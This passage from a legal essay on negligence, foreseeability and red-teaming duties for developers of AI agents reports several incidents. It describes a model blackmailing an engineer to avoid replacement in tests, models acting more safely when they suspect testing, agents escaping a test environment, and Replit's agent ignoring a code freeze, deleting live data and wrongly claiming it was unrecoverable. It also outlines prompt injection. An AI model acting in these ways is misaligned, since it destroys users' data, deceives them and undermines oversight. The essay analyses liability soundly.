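Developers of language models do something similar on a much larger scale. They define the task mathematically, let training find the internal rules that give the most accurate results, and accept not knowing what those rules are. Abungu notes that they could instead use decision trees, hand-written rules or small neural networks, which are easier to inspect but usually less accurate or harder to scale up. He calls such decisions "abstraction choices". Autonomy comes from the same kind of decision, because a developer that uses reinforcement learning gives up specifying what the model should do in every situation.

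Abungu concludes that companies accept unpredictability in exchange for performance and commercial success, and that it would be unfair to let them use it as a defence against the people their agents injure. He compares this with cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct had deprived the plaintiff of evidence. In one of these, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, who could have said what happened. California's highest court required the hotel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. The comparison only partly supports Abungu's conclusion, because the hotel had broken a safety law, whereas a company is not careless simply because it uses a neural network. The court also shifted the burden of proof on causation, not foreseeability.

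Abungu's proposed reform covers only personal injury claims against the developers of agents. He limits it to personal injury because tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money, and he cites *Hughes* as one of several British decisions that favour people with physical injuries. The reform would change nothing in states like Oregon. In states that follow the *Restatement (Third)*, judges could refuse to recognise a duty on policy grounds only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security or to other people's physical safety.

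The law would change most in states with a fact-specific approach. Judges there would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent the defendant developed. Misalignment means unexpected behaviour that conflicts with what people intended or value. The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to a particular abstraction choice. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause under the present rules.

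### The hospital that relied on a scheduling agent

Abungu tests the proposal on a case in which a hospital uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives low priority to a heart patient who needs urgent surgery, and the patient dies. The patient's estate sues the developer.

In a state that follows the *Restatement (Third)*, the judge would start by presuming that the developer owed the patient a duty. The developer might reply that AI greatly benefits health care and that open-ended obligations would put those benefits at risk. Abungu thinks this argument could succeed today. It would fail after the reform, because the usefulness of scheduling software is not an extraordinary circumstance. The estate's claim would then go ahead.

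In a fact-specific state, the estate would now have to show at the duty stage that the particular scheduling error was foreseeable. The developer would argue that it had built the agent to make hospitals more efficient, that the error emerged from an interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated that precise failure. A judge who agreed could end the case at that stage. After the reform, the judge would ask only whether the patient had suffered a personal injury through the agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The answer would clearly be yes, and the estate would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the error.

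The estate would still have a good deal to prove. A jury might ask whether the developer had tested the agent on emergencies, and whether the agent should have needed a doctor's approval before moving a heart patient down the list. The developer could blame the hospital for supplying poor data or not checking the schedule. The estate would also have to show that the patient would probably have survived with prompt surgery.

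The example is fairly favourable to Abungu, because delayed treatment is the most obvious danger of a bad hospital schedule. Many judges would probably find it foreseeable without a new rule. The reform would matter more if the agent's job had little to do with the injury. Suppose the hospital used the agent only to order supplies, but the agent got into the operating schedule and postponed the surgery to clear a corridor for a delivery. A judge applying the fact-specific approach might well call the injury unforeseeable, while under Abungu's rule the developer would owe the same duty as in the scheduling example.

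### Whether unpredictability is really a choice

Abungu responds to three possible objections to the argument about abstraction choices. The most serious is that unpredictability is intrinsic to the technology, because some behaviour emerges only when a system is large or in use, and designers cannot know everything in advance. Abungu concedes that this is persuasive, but only as a partial answer. He argues that developers could make their systems considerably less opaque and unpredictable by thinking harder about what they leave out, and that ignoring known risks is a choice.

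Mukherjee and Chang describe a difference between older and newer systems that makes Abungu's position harder to defend. Nobody can predict exactly what picture an image generator will produce, but its action is predictable because it always makes a picture. With a research agent, the user sets the purpose, while the agent decides which sources to trust, how to weigh them and how to organise the report. The means are therefore unpredictable, and customers use agents largely to avoid choosing the means themselves. A decision tree that did only what its designer specified would be a more predictable but different product.

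Abungu partly accepts this. He says plaintiffs should not have to trace an injury to a particular abstraction choice because those choices make the technology work, so its risks cannot be separated from its benefits. His argument is therefore strongest where a more predictable system could have done the same job. A hospital can schedule operations with software that follows fixed rules, and a developer that offers an agent instead has chosen flexibility over predictability. A general-purpose agent may have no such alternative. Its developer has still chosen to release it and to let it act without asking, but that choice concerns how much freedom to give the agent and has little to do with the neural network's architecture.

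Another reply is that AI companies have not ignored the problem, because they spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Abungu answers that they treat this research as secondary to performance and use it to fix problems they have already created. He also reports that researchers have fully worked out only small networks and simple tasks, and that individual neurons in large models often represent several unrelated things at once. This evidence supports his claim that the models are opaque, but it does not show that the companies could have solved the problem by trying harder. Their spending seems more relevant to breach, where a jury could count it as one sign of reasonable care.

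The last reply is that the whole industry uses these methods, so they must be reasonable. This is the easiest reply for Abungu to answer, because American courts have often held that an entire trade's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. Usual practice is still evidence of reasonable care, though, and a developer could add that the alternatives perform much worse.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, reaches a conclusion close to Abungu's by a simpler route. Courts do not excuse people for being habitually erratic, and Rane thinks they should not excuse an AI model, or the humans responsible for it, on that ground either. Her example is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land. The neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack burned, and the court judged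 him by what a man of ordinary prudence would have done. His poor judgement was no defence whether or not he could help it, so Rane's argument does not depend on whether opacity is a choice. However, a developer will say that, unlike the man, it had no warnings to make the danger plain.

### Taking precautions against something nobody foresaw

Esper and Keating, who support Abungu on narrow rulings, oppose removing foreseeability from duty altogether. They think it is unfair to require people to prevent injuries they could not have foreseen, because this goes beyond respecting others' legitimate claims and burdens people unreasonably. It would also achieve little, since nobody takes precautions against what they cannot anticipate.

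Abungu replies that his reform moves foreseeability to the later stages rather than abolishing it, so a developer that could not have foreseen any danger would still win on breach. This seems to answer the complaint about fairness, at least if juries apply the test properly. Abungu is less sure about precautions, calling that part of the objection "more persuasive but still incomplete". He says that helping injured people get compensation is worthwhile even if nobody becomes more careful. That is reasonable, but it is also a common argument for strict liability, and it does not explain why a plaintiff should have to prove carelessness.

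He gives a better answer when he suggests that the reform might encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. A precaution against a foreseeable danger often prevents unforeseeable versions of it too. The Post Office workmen could not have known that a lamp would explode, but they would have prevented the explosion if one of them had stayed behind to keep children out of the tent. Daniels's employer could have prevented his death by banning gasoline near the heater, even without foreseeing that a rat would be involved.

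Many precautions for agents work in the same way. A developer can make an agent ask before it turns on anything that produces heat, and the rule will prevent a fire whatever led the agent to try to turn on the stove. A hospital scheduler can refer every decision to downgrade an urgent patient to a doctor. The developer has to foresee only the general danger, which is what the law of breach already requires. Esper and Keating's objection still holds where no affordable precaution of this kind exists. A jury should then find that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would get nothing under Abungu's proposal.

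### What so broad a category leaves out

Abungu's category does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the customers in van der Merwe and colleagues' example of the model that hacks into bank accounts. It also excludes simpler software, claims against deployers and, arguably, some injuries that occur when an agent works as intended. For example, if two patients need the only free operating room and the agent correctly chooses the more urgent case, the other patient's death does not result from misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

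Categories such as "misuse", "misalignment" and "malfunction" would cover nearly every physical injury from an agent, because they describe the source of the trouble rather than the kind of harm. In *Hughes*, the category was burns from a lamp, so the workmen could know what to guard against. With a category that covers every injury from a misaligned agent, a developer would know to be careful but not which harms to guard against.

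Abungu's rule is therefore more accurately described as a general duty to everyone whom an agent might physically injure than as a test of foreseeability. Such a duty would not be unusual, since drivers owe one to other people on the road and judges do not reconsider it after each crash. Abungu draws support from the tort theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who think that many decisions denying a duty on grounds of foreseeability are better understood as findings that the defendant did not breach one. If they are right, recognising a broad duty would mostly change who decides the case and when.

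With that change, developers would lose a chance to end a case early, and more plaintiffs would reach a jury. Abungu thinks juries can handle the technology because they have long decided cases about complicated science, though he allows that courts may need to re-examine their procedures. But the two sides would still argue about how to describe the harm. The estate in the hospital example would tell the jury that the patient died because surgery came too late, and the developer would again blame an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

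### Whether proximate cause needs to change too

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who also favours some strict liability for AI, would change the law at this later stage. Abungu reports that Weil thinks courts will fairly easily call some AI failures foreseeable but may disagree about complex alignment failures and malicious misuse. Weil proposes holding a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

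Abungu agrees with the principle but sees no need to revise proximate cause. He argues that the existing rules give both sides a fair chance, and that plaintiffs meet the obstacle earlier, when judges decide duty. He bases this on the wording of the rules and gives no figures on how often plaintiffs win. He accepts that a claim can fail at proximate cause because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and developers will argue this about emergent behaviour. Judges can also decide the issue themselves if they think no reasonable juror could find for the plaintiff. Someone suing in a fact-specific state might therefore need both reforms, one to establish a duty and the other to win on causation.

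Weil's approach needs a narrower category of harm than Abungu's because it uses the category to decide proximate cause, and no later foreseeability test can correct a category that is too broad. Abungu's approach uses the category to decide duty, where breadth is a smaller problem because a weak claim can still fail on breach or proximate cause.

*Hughes* suggests a workable limit, which is to define the risk by what made the defendant careless. Suppose a developer was careless because it let an agent switch on a stove without asking. Burns and smoke inhalation are clearly within the risk, and a broken leg from running downstairs to escape the smoke probably is too. If a fire engine on its way to the house hits a cyclist two miles away, the developer has a much better argument against liability, though some courts might still impose it. Jurors would still disagree about borderline cases,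 but they would be comparing the injury with a particular danger.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that courts need no new rule on foreseeability, because negligence law already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. He thinks people who see a special problem with AI exaggerate how unpredictable it is. Everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes, he says, and because current systems do specific tasks, the results of those mistakes are easy to identify: a self-driving car may crash, and a diagnostic tool may misread a scan. He would treat using such a system like taking any other risk, and ask whether the risk was unreasonable given the cost of further training or supervision.

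Herbosch also takes a different view of the choices that Abungu emphasises. He considers an explainable system generally the more careful choice, because people can supervise it better, but accepts that an opaque one may bring benefits that justify its use. A jury would weigh these considerations when deciding breach. This improves on Abungu's approach by distinguishing a developer that had a good reason to use an opaque model from one that did not. But it does not help a plaintiff whose case ends at the duty stage, and Abungu's account of Cardi's survey suggests that many American courts look at duty more narrowly than Herbosch's summary of the law implies.

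Herbosch limits his argument to "weak" AI, systems built for particular tasks. He concedes that more general and autonomous systems might behave so unexpectedly that even the kind of harm would be unpredictable. The distinction is already becoming less clear, since Abungu's examples of existing agents include some that operate websites and desktop programs and others that divide a large job among agents they direct. Nobody can list such an agent's likely accidents from its intended task, as one can for a self-driving car.

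The devices and accounts that an agent can reach are a better guide to the kinds of harm that are foreseeable. An agent that controls a stove can start a fire, whatever its developer designed it to do, and an agent that can edit a hospital's operating schedule can delay surgery. A deployer usually knows what it has connected to the agent, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not. The kinds of harm that the developer can foresee therefore depend partly on what it learns before release about how people will use the model and how the model behaves with that access.

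## What adequate red-teaming would have revealed

A developer that never tests its agent with an electric stove can still lose a negligence case over a fire, because the plaintiff can rely on constructive knowledge, which here means what reasonable testing would have revealed. A federal appeals court applied this idea in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), when it upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker. According to NYU Law's course outline *Products Liability* (2014), manufacturers had to warn of any danger that reasonable foresight would reveal, and the court held them to the foresight of an expert with a duty to test its product.

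An asbestos manufacturer had to investigate one material and a few diseases, whereas the developer of a general-purpose agent has to choose which of countless situations to red-team. The two sides in an AI case would therefore argue mostly about which tests a careful developer would have run, and how many times.

### From a missing test to an injury

A plaintiff who relies on constructive knowledge has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test, that the test would have shown the behaviour, and that a reasonable response to the result would have prevented the injury. Suppose the developer of the home agent had tested it only with lights and thermostats. The resident's lawyer could easily argue that a careful developer would also have tested it with anything that produces heat. The lawyer would find it harder to show that the agent would have misbehaved during the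 test, because it may misbehave rarely, or only in homes with a certain mix of devices. The developer might also argue that it would have responded by putting a warning in the manual, which would not have prevented the injury because the resident was asleep.

Whether the developer should have run the test is a question of breach, and what the test would have revealed is a question of factual causation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not only that the model did. Gabriel Weil thinks this will be so hard to prove with opaque models that courts should adopt strict liability instead.

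Ramakrishnan replies that American judges often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer gives no warning, for instance, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded one. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman who fell fatally ill after an overdose of a prescribed drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages.

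A missing test is less directly connected to an injury than an overdose is, because a test prevents nothing until somebody acts on the result. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that Calabresi's rule may be especially generous to plaintiffs. Many plaintiffs would do better to run the missing test themselves. Nobody could repeat the search for the sailor, but a court could order a developer that still has the old version of its model to give the plaintiff's expert access to it. The expert would also need to recreate the tools and devices the agent was using.

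The developer may say that no response would have worked. Weil argues that when current science cannot predict or prevent a behaviour, a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should use it. A reasonable response to a bad test result can therefore include delaying or cancelling the release.

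### The Hand formula and the limits of custom

No developer can run every test, so the jury has to decide how much testing was enough. The best-known guide comes from Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York. In 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose after a tug's crew worked on the mooring lines, and she sank in the Hudson. Her attendant was ashore, so nobody noticed that she was leaking. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A person is careless if they omit a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand found the owner partly at fault.

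Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now attach to his name. The modern version compares the cost of each additional precaution with the additional harm it prevents. In an example of Ramakrishnan's, a developer faces a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million to reduce the risk to 1%, $50 million to reduce it to 0.5%, or $200 million to reduce it to 0.1%. The cheapest option prevents an expected loss of $2 billion. The middle option costs another $40 million and prevents another $1 billion, and the most expensive costs a further $150 million and prevents a further $800 million. The modern Hand test would therefore require the most expensive option. However, the developer is worth only $5 billion, so if it considered only its own possible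 losses, it would stop at the cheapest.

Jurors rarely see this formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to lawyers and judges for explaining what makes a precaution reasonable.

A developer will often say that it ran the same tests as its competitors. Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale after their captains, who had no working radio receivers, missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs liable because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

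Under this rule, a developer that skips a red-teaming test its competitors run will find the omission hard to explain, particularly if those competitors have published their methods. A developer that runs the same tests as its competitors is in a better position, but could still lose if the whole industry neglects a cheap test for an obvious danger.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

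Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs on average, and each run is independent. If p is the chance of failure in one run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 1,000 test runs, the developer has about a 9.5% chance of having seen the fault. The chance reaches 50% at about 7,000 runs and 95% at about 30,000. If customers use the agent a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

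The 50% mark matters in court because a plaintiff normally has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the jury thinks a careful developer would have run 1,000 tests, those tests would probably have missed the fault, and the plaintiff will lose unless the judge relaxes the rules. If the jury thinks the right number was 10,000, the tests would have had a 63% chance of finding it.

Red-teaming can also miss rare failures. A developer that sees no failures in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than about three times in 1,000. At a million runs a day, the agent could still fail almost 3,000 times a day.

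Whether 30,000 runs would be reasonable depends on the costs involved. In this invented example, each test run costs $2, and the developer thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance its agent has a fault of this kind. One failure in 1,000 injures somebody, and the average injury costs $50,000. If the fault went unnoticed for a year, it would cause about 36 injuries and $1.8 million of harm. Repairing it before release would cost $100,000, so finding it would save $1.7 million. The expected saving is 20% of $1.7 million, multiplied by the chance that testing finds the fault.

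| Test runs | Cost of testing | Chance of finding the fault, if there is one | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 9.5% | $32,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 63% | $215,000 |
| 30,000 | $60,000 | 95% | $323,000 |
| 60,000 | $120,000 | 99.8% | $339,000 |

On these figures, a developer that stopped at 1,000 runs would be negligent under the Hand formula, because another 29,000 runs would cost $58,000 and save about $291,000. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 runs would cost $60,000 and save only $16,000, so a jury should not blame a developer for stopping at 30,000. Beyond about 28,000 runs, each additional run costs more than it saves.

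The answer changes if each run costs $200 because a specialist has to set up the house and review what the agent did. Even the first run would then save only about $34 on average, so the formula would not require mass testing. It might still require making the agent ask for confirmation before switching on anything hot. If that step cost $50,000 and prevented all the injuries, the expected saving would be $360,000, and a plaintiff would do better to argue about the missing confirmation step than about the missing tests.

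### Why real testing finds less than the formula predicts

The formula assumes independent runs, but test runs often resemble one another. Suppose the fault appears in only one home in every 100, and in one run in every 100 there. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A developer that simulates 100 homes and tests each 300 times has done 30,000 runs, but its chance of finding the fault is about 62% instead of 95%, because it may not have simulated any affected home. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore ask how varied the tests were as well as how many there were.

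Failures can also depend on what happened earlier in the same session. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) study a highly simplified mathematical model of how a language model chooses its next words. In their example, based on a real case in which lawyers filed a brief citing invented decisions, the system restates the facts, produces six pieces of sound legal analysis and then makes up a precedent. Someone who checked only the beginning would have found nothing wrong. The example illustrates why a thousand short tests may not reveal what an agent does near the end of a long job, but it has a single component with values the researchers assigned, so it cannot show how often real systems fail like this.

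Real use also differs from test conditions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that most red-teaming looks for flaws in a model by itself and neglects behaviour that emerges when the model interacts with users, other software and its surroundings. They report that most testing is in English, and that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about law, ethics or other cultures. They acknowledge that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, and recommend continued monitoring afterwards. Testing the model by itself would miss the stove fault, because the fault involves a particular house.

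*Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) proposes describing AI hazards as combinations of technical and human conditions instead of specific faulty outputs. This makes it easier to say what each company could have foreseen. For the home agent, the conditions would include its access to a stove, the missing confirmation step and the sleeping user.

A more recent difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The card reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, its failure rate in testing will understate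 the rate in real use, and more runs will not correct the error. A developer that knows this, as Anthropic did, would find it harder to defend a plan that relied on obviously artificial tests.

### What developers' tests found and missed in 2025 and 2026

Tests have been fairly good at revealing what a model can do. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that threshold, according to Ramakrishnan. The company had more than a year's warning. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model from public release because of its hacking ability. After results like these, neither company could easily claim that such abilities were a surprise.

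Tests have also revealed behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even though the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because of how readily it schemed and deceived, and Anthropic trained the model further before release. The blackmail scenario was contrived and left the model few other options, so the 84% figure doesn't show how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. But after this test, it would be very difficult for Anthropic to argue that blackmail by one of its agents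 was unforeseeable.

Ramakrishnan draws a similar conclusion about fraud, calling the risk of it by leading models "readily foreseeable" because researchers have seen such models deceive people in simulated workplaces without being instructed to. This conclusion concerns the kind of harm. To decide how much a developer should have spent on preventing fraud, a jury would still need to consider how likely it was in the particular product.

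The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the clearest example of testing missing a problem. OpenAI's required tests did not measure sycophancy, so repeating them would not have revealed it. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

This record gives plaintiffs a strong case against a developer that never looked for a behaviour that published methods can elicit in most runs, as with the blackmail test. Their case is much weaker for a rare fault that depends on one household's devices, because a developer could have tested diligently and still missed it.

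### Rane's paradox and how she would resolve it

In the foreseeability paradox that Rane describes, ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will fail, partly because its fluency leads them to assume that it understands the world as a person does. The company that built the system has the access, money and expertise to find out, but it has little to gain from looking or from publishing what it finds.

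She exaggerates the secrecy when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic report such testing in their system cards. But the problem with incentives remains, because the company still decides what to test, how thoroughly, and which results to include.

Rane proposes legal presumptions that a company could rebut with evidence. A court would presume that an AI system is less predictable than a person, that it behaves differently from one, and that nobody should use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. To rebut them, a company could show that it had published a detailed analysis of how the system behaves and fails, and that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of real uses. It could also let outsiders verify its data and code, confidentially if necessary. It would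 need a fresh review before anyone put the system to a different use. Rane's example is software built to help with bail decisions that its makers later sold for sentencing.

Rane's presumption that AI is unpredictable would not let defendants argue that unpredictable harm is unforeseeable. She describes AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable". Companies know that their systems will do surprising things, so she argues that they must either investigate or accept responsibility. If a self-driving car hit a jaywalker, the company would have to show how it had tested the car with pedestrians who cross in unexpected places, not simply say that it had done "sufficient" testing.

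The proposal's main attraction is that it would make good testing more valuable in court, but some of its details are less convincing. Rane wants testing on the full range of possible inputs, which no developer of a general-purpose agent can achieve. Her presumption against AI in dangerous settings doesn't account for how dangerous the human alternative is, so a hospital might have to justify using software that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. She also expects companies to share test results because disclosure would reduce their responsibility. That reduction makes sense for a customer who can read the results and decide not to buy, but a pedestrian has no such choice and is no safer because a company has disclosed that its car sometimes fails to detect jaywalkers.

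### When test records help the other side

Lawyers would probably also warn a developer that, as Ramakrishnan points out, records of careful testing create "attack surface" for plaintiffs. The records can help prove that the product causes a certain harm and that the company knew about it. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation when a defendant was recklessly indifferent to other people's safety.

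Two hypothetical companies sell similar home agents. One tests thoroughly, finds a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, reduces it to once in 100,000 and releases the product. The other barely tests and releases its agent with the same fault, still occurring once in 10,000 runs. At a million runs a day each, the careful company's agent fails ten times a day and the careless company's fails 100 times. But someone injured by the careful company's agent may find a memo in which the company predicted ten dangerous failures a day, while someone injured by the other agent must pay experts to reconstruct what its maker should have known.

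Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a company that neglects testing can be liable for what it should have discovered. This reduces the advantage of ignorance but does not eliminate it, because the plaintiff still has to prove what the missing tests would have shown, and punitive damages are harder to win against a company that can say it did not know of the risk. Evidence law also gives little protection to a company that does test carefully. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, but this rule does not cover tests run before the product went on sale.

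The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan compares a model that runs on the developer's servers, which can log its use, with one that anybody can download. The victim of a cyberattack will find it much harder to prove that the attacker used the downloadable model. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to make its model downloadable, even if that is more dangerous.

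Careful companies also benefit from their records. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the family of a teenager who killed himself, both sides rely on testing. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a company needs records to support that defence.

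Records will help or hurt a company depending largely on how it responded to what they showed. A developer that found a fault, fixed most of it and recorded why the remaining risk was acceptable can give a jury a reasonable account of its conduct. One that found the fault and did nothing is worse off than if it had never looked, and probably should be. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone can remove the incentive to avoid looking for faults, and favours legal duties to investigate risks under independent supervision.

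### Judging the tests after the accident

Jurors who know how an accident happened may find it hard to imagine not knowing. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured this hindsight bias with a case about flooding. Of the participants who had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution, 24% thought it should. Of those who were told that a flood had already happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. An instruction warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

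The effect could be particularly strong in a case about missing tests. After a fire, a test with a stove at night seems the obvious one to have run, but beforehand it was one of thousands of possible cheap tests, including ones with the garage door, the bath taps and the medicine cabinet. The fairer figure to consider is the cost of all the tests a developer would have needed to run in order to include that one, although a plaintiff's lawyer will point out how little the one test would have cost. Rane also cites research suggesting that people are biased towards judging an outcome more foreseeable when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child.

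Evidence from before the accident is the best protection against hindsight bias. A dated test plan shows what the developer considered and why it left some things out. Competitors' system cards from the same period show what other specialists thought worth testing. An expert who doesn't know about the accident could also draw up a reasonable test plan using only the product's description, and the jury could see whether it included the stove. These measures sometimes favour the plaintiff. If three competitors were already testing their agents with heating appliances, that is evidence that the risk was foreseeable at the time.

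### Letting the jury infer carelessness from what the agent did

For some accidents, Ramakrishnan would let the plaintiff reach a jury without evidence about testing. Negligence law already has a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows jurors to infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that usually results from it. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI, the "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which clearly flawed behaviour by a model, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, would be enough evidence of breach for the case to go to the jury. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove this.

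A malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Hacking into bank accounts, as the model does, would qualify. Switching on a stove, as the agent does, probably would not, because a person who did the same by mistake would be careless at most. Ramakrishnan suggests other definitions that could include the stove case, such as behaviour that violates clear public expectations of safety or the developer's own specific intentions. The bank customers would face another obstacle, because negligence law seldom recognises a duty to protect people from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover losses from an agent's fraud or similar misconduct.

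The argument for the inference is that an egregious failure suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The inference would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models.

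The argument is weaker for very widely used products. Suppose an agent commits something like a theft once in ten million runs. With a million runs a day, it will do so about every ten days. A developer that had tested it 30,000 times would have had only a 0.3% chance of seeing this. A single terrible incident is therefore poor evidence that the developer was careless, unless something suggests the behaviour was common or easy to provoke. This is a good reason to prefer the milder version, under which the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to.

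Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that if plaintiffs can win by pointing to the malfunction, they have less reason to investigate how the company tested its product, and the public learns less. But Ramakrishnan thinks it would be wrong to make injured people pay for that investigation for everyone else's benefit. Many plaintiffs will investigate anyway, since proof of serious wrongdoing tends to increase damages, and the plaintiffs in *Raine* made detailed allegations about testing.

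In a second article, *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts treat the system's safety architecture, such as its limits and safeguards, as indirect evidence of how careful the people behind it were. This could partly offset the weakness of inferring carelessness from a single incident. If a jury learned that the agent could spend money or operate a stove without any check, it would have a firmer basis for blaming the developer than the incident alone, and would not need to estimate how many test runs it would have taken to find the fault.

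Allowing the jury to infer carelessness from the malfunction could also reduce the danger that careful companies suffer for keeping records. At present a developer with no records can wait for the plaintiff to prove what it should have tested. If the jury could draw the inference, offering no evidence would be risky. The developer would want to show its test plans, failure rates and reasons for deciding to release, and companies that had tested properly would have the most evidence to offer.

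## When an agent acts against its instructions

Developers and users often try to make an agent safe by telling it what not to do. If the agent does it anyway, they will argue that they took care and that the agent's disobedience caused the harm. A court then has to decide whether the agent's act was a superseding cause or the danger that made it careless to rely on an instruction.

An agent can act against its instructions in two ways. It may disregard a clear instruction while pursuing its task, or it may obey a command that a stranger has planted in a web page, email or document, which engineers call prompt injection. Prompt injection can work because the agent receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. A defendant can then blame the stranger, but there is no such person to blame if the agent disregarded an instruction unprompted.

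### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers make software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was to change nothing. Tom's Hardware quotes one directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

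On the ninth day, some database queries came back empty, and the agent responded by running commands that deleted live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore them. SaaStr eventually recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Because Replit made these changes after the accident, a plaintiff in federal court would need other evidence that a careful company would already have separated the databases.

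The agent broke its instructions, but Lemkin could only ask it to observe the freeze. SaaStr says enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture", because Lemkin had no switch to lock the code or the data. The Register, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes him as saying the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted about the problem.

### PocketOS and the agent that went too far

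PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway. A coding agent from the software company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page.

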